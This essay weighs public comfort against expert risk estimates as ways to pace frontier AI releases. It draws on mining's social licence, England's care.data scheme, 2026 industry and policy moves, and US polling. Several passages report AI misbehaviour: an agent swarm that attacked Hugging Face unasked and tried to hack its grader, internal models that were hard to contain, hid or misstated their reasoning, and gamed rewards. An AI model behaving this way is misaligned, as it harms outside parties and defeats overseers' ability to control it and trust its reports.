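# Should the Pace of Frontier AI Deployment Follow Public Comfort or Expert Risk Estimates?

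## What is a social licence, and how could it set the pace of AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and when they finish one, they decide whether to make it available to everyone, to selected users, only to their own staff, or to no one. People who think these decisions come too fast or too slowly want someone to pace them, which means setting their speed deliberately. Pacing can refer to how fast models improve or how fast companies release them. These speeds can differ, because a company may keep improving models without releasing them.

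Public comfort and expert risk estimates are two commonly proposed measurements for setting the pace of AI releases. Public comfort is how acceptable people say a technology or its pace is. Surveys measure it, as do deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people give their views before and after they study balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue. An expert risk estimate is a specialist's judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, and it may be based on tests, models, past incidents or forecasts. Either measurement becomes a pacing signal when a decision-maker uses it to speed up, slow down or hold a release.

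### Four combinations of comfort and risk

Suppose a company has a model ready to release. Evaluators inside and outside the company have tried to make it do harm and judge the risk low, but most people are uneasy and would rather the company waited. Or suppose people like the company's products and look forward to the next one, but the evaluators have found something alarming. What should happen to the release date in each case?

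| | Low estimated risk | High estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High public comfort** | Both signals favour release | People welcome a model that specialists consider dangerous |
| **Low public comfort** | People resist a model that specialists consider safe enough | Both signals favour holding the model back |

The decision is easy to reach when public comfort is high and experts' estimated risk is low, or the reverse. It may still be wrong, since the public and the experts can overlook the same danger. The decision is harder when the public is comfortable with a deployment that experts consider high-risk, or uneasy about one they consider low-risk.

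If a model looks safe but is unpopular, waiting for the public to accept it means losing whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Releasing it means imposing it on people who have said they do not want it, based on a risk estimate that most of them cannot check. If a model is popular but looks dangerous, releasing it exposes users and bystanders to a harm they may know nothing about, while holding it back denies people something they are content to have. Anyone who would let public comfort set the pace has to accept both delaying the first model and releasing the second. But a campaigner who expects the public to be cautious may like the rule for an unpopular model and drop it for a popular one. A company may likewise cite its evaluators when they are reassuring and its user numbers when they are not.

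A social licence is the continuing acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. The idea offers one reason why public comfort should count even when the law allows an AI release and the estimated risk is low. The mining industry used it to answer a similar question three decades ago.

### Origins in mining

The term "social licence" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. According to *The social license to operate* (2019), a conference paper on the term's first twenty years in mining, Cooney used it at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997 to argue that companies needed more than a legal licence from government. Mining firms were then working in countries where they could not predict how they would be received. *Conceptualising social licence to operate*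 (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) explains that better communications had also given people living near a mine new ways to damage its owner's finances and reputation. By Cooney's account, the idea began inside the industry, as companies tried to manage the political and social risks around their projects. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, he remarks that many people might suppose it began in civil society, because opponents of mining now assert the need for a social licence as an inviolable principle.

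Cooney popularised the phrase but did not coin it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in an American doctoral thesis awarded in May 1996, a Shell executive's speech that June and an Australian banker's remarks that August. All three used it in passing, as though their audience already knew it. Vanclay also found the shorter "licence to operate", with the same meaning, throughout a Royal Society of Arts inquiry into the future of British companies, held from 1993 to 1995, and in the chemical industry during the same years. The idea is therefore older than in Cooney's account and involved more industries, but it still came from managers worried about being able to keep operating. When managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition in the late 1990s, they found none and settled on "meeting social expectations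 beyond the law".

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier divide social licence into levels. In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, they recount how a study of fifteen years of local attitudes to one mine led them to this idea. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws the licence. If people see the project as legitimate, meaning that it keeps to the established rules, they accept it, though they may only tolerate it. If they also find the company credible, they approve. At the highest level, where there is full trust, they identify with the project and see its future as bound up with their own. A company can move up or down these levels, which is one reason "licence" is a poor word, since nobody issues a document that protects the company for a fixed term.

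To find out what raises acceptance, Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed residents of an Australian mining region over time. They used path analysis, a statistical method for testing whether an assumed chain of causes fits the observed correlations. Three things affected acceptance by changing how much residents trusted the company: the mine's damage to local social infrastructure, the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and whether residents thought the staff dealt with them fairly. Residents who felt fairly treated, for example, trusted the company more and so were more willing to accept the mine.

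A study of one region and one industry is weak evidence for a general rule, and path analysis cannot prove causation. But a later meta-analysis of ten studies published between 2008 and 2022, *Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license*, also found that fair procedures significantly raised acceptance of resource projects. The strength of the effect differed between developed and developing countries but not significantly between mining and other industries, which gives some reason to expect the effect in industries that were not studied.

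### Permission, consent, trust and use

A social licence is easy to confuse with several related ideas, the simplest of which is legal permission. A regulator grants legal permission under rules fixed in advance, and a company that has it may still face a hostile public. Stuart and colleagues describe a common scheme in which an organisation needs a legal licence, a political licence (the backing of the current government) and a social licence, and can hold any of these without the others.

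A social licence is collective. When a community accepts or rejects a mine, the outcome also applies to residents who disagree. With individual consent, one person can refuse a medical procedure or a research study without stopping anyone else from taking part.

Trust is a cause of acceptance in Moffat and Zhang's results, and it marks the highest level of social licence on Thomson and Boutilier's scale. People can accept a project from a company they do not much trust if they think the rules governing it are sound or the jobs are worth having.

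For AI, the most important confusion is mistaking use for social licence. Stuart and colleagues report a distinction from renewable energy research between society's acceptance of a technology and its policies, acceptance by people living near a project, and acceptance by the market. Heavy use of a chatbot is market acceptance. It is a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from behaviour, whereas a survey answer is a stated preference. Somebody may use a chatbot daily because an employer expects it and still think that AI companies should slow down, just as a commuter can depend on a motorway and oppose widening it. AI also affects people who do not use it.

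### Care.data, a lawful scheme without acceptance

England's care.data programme shows how wide the gap between law and public acceptance can become. The plan was to copy coded information every month from the records of general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors of the National Health Service), link it to hospital records, and make it available to planners and researchers. One official aim was economic growth. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) sets out the legal basis. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 created a national information centre with the power to obtain identifiable patient data, and GPs' contracts obliged them to hand over the data unless a patient opted out.

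That authority was about as strong as a statute could make it. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015) shows that the Act overrode the main protections of the Data Protection Act, so neither doctors nor patients had a legal right to stop the transfer. The health secretary offered an opt-out, but no law guaranteed it, and the data-protection regulator said it could not police it.

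The planners also had reason to expect approval. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences claimed strong public support for research on medical records, and argued that the bodies guarding those records were more cautious than patients would be. Carter and colleagues doubt that this support could extend to care.data. Most of what researchers knew about patients' attitudes came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often of a disease they had an interest in. Care.data enrolled everyone by default, for research questions that nobody could specify in advance.

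In January 2014 every household in England was sent a leaflet about care.data, a scheme for sharing patient data. The leaflet, "Better Information Means Better Care", explained the benefits but left out the risks, although the information centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients. It had no opt-out form, and many people threw it away as junk mail. Concern among patients and doctors grew so quickly that in February the government postponed data collection until the autumn. One Oxford GP had threatened to opt out every patient on the practice's list. In July the British Medical Association resolved that the scheme should not continue in its present form. In August the magazine *Pulse* reported a survey of more than 400 GPs in which 31% intended to opt their patients out unless the scheme became opt-in, although opting them out would have been unlawful. The scheme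 never recovered, and it ended three years after its announcement in 2013, as Vezyridis records in *Against false dichotomies in the politics and ethics of big data*.

Better publicity might not have saved care.data. Carter and colleagues note that volunteers for medical research seldom take in the details of consent forms. They rely on cues that the enterprise is sound, such as who is asking, whether the institution has a good name, and whether the work serves the public. Care.data offered few such cues. It also went against the expectation that what a patient tells a GP stays with the GP, and its commercial aims left people unsure whether it was a public good at all. Sterckx and colleagues read all 201 comments that people had left on the programme's website by June 2015 and found similar complaints about transparency, confidentiality, commercial use and the opt-out. Because the commenters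 were self-selected, their remarks show what kinds of worries people had but not how common each one was. One commenter had "no particular problem with the general idea of data sharing" but objected to the "underhand way" of doing it. Moffat and Zhang found something similar around Australian mines.

Experts disagreed about care.data, so it is not a clear case of low public comfort and low risk. The Royal College of General Practitioners still believed in December 2014 that the project could bring enormous health benefits, but *Care.data and access to UK health records* judged the protection of anonymity flawed and the criteria for access to the data unclear. In June 2014, four months after the postponement, an official review exposed misuse of data by the information centre's predecessor. Parliament had by then narrowed the purposes for which the centre could release data. The public was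 uneasy before some of the evidence that justified its unease came out, so dismissing that unease as ignorance would have meant misjudging the risk.

### Managing opposition

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, make the best-known criticism of social licence from within mining research, which concerns whose interests it serves. They went back to *Breaking New Ground*, a landmark 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, and found that companies that felt distrusted and threatened had adopted the idea to respond to opposition and keep the sector viable. They grant that it drew attention to social questions in an industry dominated by engineering. But they argue that companies still focused on the risks communities posed to a mine, while communities wanted to know how the mine would benefit or harm them.

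Stuart and colleagues report that some companies can claim to be accepted because they define the issues as purely local, marginalise dissenters and manage their reputation. If having a licence means only that nobody has managed to stop the work, poor, divided or powerless communities can never withdraw one. Vanclay defends the concept but concedes that, although protest shows a licence is missing, the absence of protest does not show that people have granted one.

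Other critics worry that the idea gives opponents too much power. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) argues that the term has no agreed meaning and threatens the rule of law, because its adherents refuse to accept the outcome of a proper legal process as valid until the project has won some further, undefined approval. An opinion piece, Convivium's *Social licence and democratic institutions*, adds that only someone with the authority to grant a licence can give one, and that advocates citing favourable polls have no such authority. *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that even genuine approval by the affected community is one consideration among several and does not settle whether a practice ought to go ahead. Calling acceptance a licence also does not settle whether morality requires people's consent before others expose them to a shared risk.

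Owen and Kemp's criticism applies especially to AI. If a comfort score decided when a company could release its next model, the company would have a reason to raise the score, and advertising or free products might raise it without making any model safer. The Canadian objection is weaker where the law doesn't require a model to be reviewed before release, as a mine is before it opens, because there is then no considered public decision for a poll to undermine.

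### When the community is a whole population

Researchers have already applied the concept to whole countries. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues compared Australia, China and Chile. They asked how trust in mining depends on whether the public thinks that the benefits are fairly shared, that the industry treats society fairly and that its governance is sound. In *National level paths to the mining industry’s Social Licence to Operate*, Moffat applied a similar analysis to a 2016 survey of 1,091 Finns, noting that earlier research had concentrated on communities near mines. So researchers can at least study a national social licence with surveys, but it differs from a local one in several ways.

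The first difference between mining and AI is personal contact. Residents near a mine meet its staff, and Moffat and Zhang found that the quality of those meetings mattered. Hardly anyone meets the staff of an AI company. People know the product, the news coverage and perhaps the chief executive's face, so their confidence in whoever governs the industry has to replace much of what personal dealings provide near a mine.

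The public also has less direct bargaining power over AI than a village has over a mine. A village can block a road, and the cost of the delay gives the mining company a reason to negotiate. Local opposition to data centres is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it directly affects buildings and only indirectly affects the release of models. People across a country who are uneasy about AI have to act through elections, legislation or boycotts, or rely on a company's own promise to consult the public before it deploys. Without some such channel, a poll showing that most people want a slower pace changes nothing, and the public is as powerless as the community that Stuart and colleagues describe.

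Vanclay holds that a social licence is a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, and an ongoing relationship that no assessment at a single moment can capture. Boutilier and Thomson did try to measure it, by asking representatives of groups with a stake in a Bolivian mine to rate about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. The overall score made sense and matched what people said aloud about the mine, but the separate scores for each level did not build on one another as the theory required. They did so only after further studies in three countries, a revised list of 15 statements and a change to the theory. This suggests that a general level of support is fairly easy to measure, but that it is much harder to tell whether the support is grudging tolerance or real trust. That difference affects how well the support will survive the first serious accident, and a poll with one question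 about AI is unlikely to show it.

Another weakness of general questions is that people can support something in general but object to a particular case of it. Surveys have long found high support for wind power, but weaker support among people living beside a proposed wind farm. The Academy of Medical Sciences overlooked this difference when it inferred approval of looser rules on records from approval of medical research. Comfort or discomfort with "AI" may likewise be a poor guide to how people feel about a particular model, such as one that can run a company's accounts unsupervised.

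It is also unclear whose comfort should count. A mine has neighbours, but researchers still dispute who qualifies as a stakeholder and how to weigh one group against another. A model released in one country is soon used in many, and some of the harms that specialists worry about would cross borders. A national poll leaves out most of the people such a release affects, and it gives the same weight to someone whose job is at stake as to someone who has barely heard of the technology.

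Lastly, pollsters have to specify which pace they are asking about. People who tell an interviewer that AI is moving too fast may mean how fast models improve, how fast companies release them, or how fast their own employer is adopting them. Holding back a release would address only the second of these complaints, and it would not restrict a more capable model that the company is already using internally.

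## What sets the pace of frontier AI now?

A company decides whether to release a frontier model mainly by running its own tests and comparing the results with its safety framework, which lists the safeguards it will add once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's new safety monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra, and customers were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according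 to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The risk estimate slowed some of OpenAI's work, but Astra still went on sale within a month.

The US government has also influenced release timing, mostly through requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, as Stan (2026) described in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. An executive order had already asked some companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review. By August the White House was planning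 to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed a lull at the frontier that month and compared it to the caution flag in a motor race, though there was no formal agreement to slow down.

Competition discourages AI companies from slowing down, though in theory any leading company could do so whenever it liked. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that rivalry produced some of the technology's biggest leaps, and that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. A company that waits may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. This pressure can also affect how executives treat warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety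 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Companies also have a principled argument for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models early and often. If each release is only a little more capable than the last, people discover what the models can do while mistakes are still fairly small. Developers learn about faults that their own tests missed, and schools, employers and legislators get time to adjust, which they wouldn't if a company worked in secret for years and then released everything at once. On this view, people become comfortable with AI through experience, so companies shouldn't wait for public comfort before releasing models.

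The argument holds only if releases are far enough apart for people to respond to one before the next arrives, and if the damage from each can be repaired. The public must also have access to something close to the company's best model, because people can't adapt to a model they have never seen. When a company gives a model to selected customers first, only those customers can start adapting to it. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) warns that such restricted releases are adding to concern about a few companies holding too much power.

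### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the signatories help set the pace themselves, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

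On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

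The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether they kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would give more time for public deliberation. But under the three steps, the public would have a say in the pace of AI only through the governments it elects.

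Three rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. OpenAI was already moving this way and had just asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Those who agreed had not settled what "slow" meant, and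 Altman expected progress to stay rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be".

On 29 September, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and leaders of Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. These layers check a company's controls but don't set a speed for releases or a level of risk at which a release must stop. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and he told the companies to police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start",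 while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

Eight weeks later, the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

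The sources were anonymous and may not represent their colleagues, but neither company's reply contradicted them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. Internal use would also leave the public adapting to models well behind the frontier, which weakens the case for iterative deployment.

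On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
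3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. It had also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where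 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would postpone dangerous capabilities. The six-week delay postponed them by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These estimates are medians from wide ranges and depend on the model's assumptions. Still, they show that a delay can considerably weaken a company's position against its rivals while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

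OpenAI made its own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of several capability thresholds before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that, outside Anthropic, Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" in Washington.

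### The case against slowing

The most common objection to slowing down is that if American companies do it alone, Chinese companies will catch up, and the most powerful models may end up with a government that cares less about the risks. Berkowitz reports that Sacks was among those making this argument the day the September essay came out, and that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar change of heart.

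Amodei accepts much of this, and it limits his plan. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than US companies' lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. He would protect that lead by blocking advanced chip exports to China and China's remote access to data centres, and by making models harder to steal or copy. He would then use part of the lead to work on safety.

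Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for this to work, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He argues that the US should instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. The short lead can therefore support racing, a modest delay or a treaty, depending on how long someone thinks safety will take and whether they expect China to negotiate.

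Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison holds only to the extent that each side can check on the other, and Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that verification will be difficult.

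Sacks's second objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Commentators have suggested other motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also help them strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, writes that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

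Anthropic has since met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its own training before any law required it to. OpenAI says it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage. But a rule can be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. The rule's details matter more than the company's motive, and some details count against regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking comfortable rules would normally want protection from both lawsuits and stricter state laws. A separate objection is that companies should not set everyone's pace, however good their motives.

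Slowing down also means losing some of AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured in time. He responds that progress will still seem fast, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

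It is also hard to decide which part of AI development to slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts data it hasn't seen. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns through trial, error and reward. Mills describes how models trained this way become better at gaming their rewards, so a limit on pretraining alone could increase risk by giving companies a reason to put more effort into this later stage.

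### What state laws require

The United States has no federal law of the kind Amodei wants, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe their main requirements.

| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
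| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

These laws help outsiders see how a company judges its own risks, and the Illinois audits will add a check that does not depend on the company's word. The laws influence the pace indirectly, because a developer will find it harder to quietly break a promise it has published. None of the requirements in the table refers to public acceptance, so a company could meet all of them while releasing a model that most residents of the state opposed.

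### Data centres and the midterm elections

The public has had a more direct effect on the huge data centres used to train and run frontier models. People who live near them worry about electricity bills, water shortages and environmental damage. IHRB reports that communities in a growing number of countries are mobilising against these projects, and that US lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on certain new ones until their effects are assessed. Residents often felt that telling companies their concerns changed nothing. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts that bind developers to promises about local jobs, infrastructure or the environment, but notes that their success depends on the community's bargaining power.

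Neighbours have the same kind of leverage over a data centre as over a mine, but it is a crude way to pace AI. Computing power limits what companies can offer, as OpenAI's halt on new subscriptions showed, so enough blocked projects could slow both training and sales. But blocking a data centre holds back useful and dangerous models alike, and does nothing about models that companies have already trained. Neighbours may also object for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as water use, which might bother them just as much at a bottling plant.

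Elections also put pressure on AI companies. Berkowitz wrote, 51 days before the November 2026 midterms, that legislators had suddenly realised there were "points to be won by cracking down" on AI. Some were pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If so, public discomfort helped produce the September agreement, although the Hugging Face attack and the speed of recent progress would also explain it.

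The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and take over in January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had signaled they were "unhappy about AI", and expects Democrats to regulate it more actively. But people vote on many issues at once, so the result is weak evidence about the pace they want. The election may not change the law soon, either. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, and thinks enough Republican support to override a veto is possible but unlikely.

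### How much each signal counts today

Expert risk estimates have the stronger influence on decisions about particular models. They led to OpenAI's pauses and the staggered release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's six-week delay was more of a precaution, since Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. But the companies employ many of the experts and can decide how much to heed them. The employees in Mills's report feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The embedded evaluators can report a problem but have no legal power to stop a release.

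Public comfort has much less influence on release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic gave security, monitoring and alignment as reasons for their delays, and neither cited public opinion. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the signing of the accord about the need to build public confidence. He was treating that confidence as something for companies to earn while they continued their work. For now the public can delay a data centre or vote out a legislator, but it has no formal way to hold back a model.

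## What do opinion surveys say about comfort with AI, and can they be trusted?

A government or company that wanted public comfort to affect release dates would probably start with opinion surveys, which are quick, cheap and plentiful. US surveys show that most adults think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that when the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

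Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February, whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 63% chose too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 1% of Americans thought it was advancing too slowly.

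In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. That is an unusually large majority, but the only downside in the question was a slower pace, which most respondents already wanted. Support might have been lower if the question had also included delays to new medicines or China taking the lead in AI.

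### How wording changes the numbers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, meaning the pollsters picked people at random instead of accepting volunteers. Their questions differed, but each survey found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

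The size of the gap depended on the question and the answer choices. In June, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. People could say they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer.

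| Question to US adults in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Pew, February: effect on society over 20 years? | 40% | 16% | 31% equally both, 13% not sure |
| Pew, February: effect on you personally over 20 years? | 31% | 23% | 27% equally both, 19% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, September: more harm or more good? | 53% | 34% | 13% gave no opinion |

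Subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones gives a comfort score of −43 for Pew's June question and −19 for Quinnipiac's. The middle answer probably explains much of the difference, though the questions also ask about different things. In Pew's February questions, negative answers are not a majority. More people are negative than positive under every wording, but a rule that allowed releases only when fewer than half the public were uneasy could give opposite results in the same year, depending on the question used.

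Survey answers about extreme risks need particularly careful interpretation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but the poll did not measure how large they think it is. A person could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three.

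### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

Americans are using AI more even though most think it is advancing too fast. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, 49% said they used one, and 24% did so daily. The question's wording changed slightly between the surveys, but the share using ChatGPT also rose, from 34% to 44% in a year.

The contrast between using AI and worrying about it is clearest among younger people. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In June, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

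Some people would trust what the public does over what it tells pollsters. Saying that AI is moving "too quickly" takes almost no effort, while using a chatbot takes time and sometimes money. Among chatbot users in Pew's February survey, 61% said the tools helped their productivity, and 51% used them for fun, so at least some use is voluntary. People also seem able to refuse, since half of adults don't use chatbots, and 60% of those non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. On this view, people who keep using AI have accepted it, even if they say it is moving too quickly.

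But people also use things they cannot easily avoid. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, often without asking for them. Among chatbot users with jobs, 63% use chatbots for work. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it there fell from 58% to 45%. Some of these workers will have welcomed the help, but others may have felt they had to keep up with colleagues who were already working faster. A quarter of chatbot users told Pew they enjoyed using chatbots "not too much" or "not at all".

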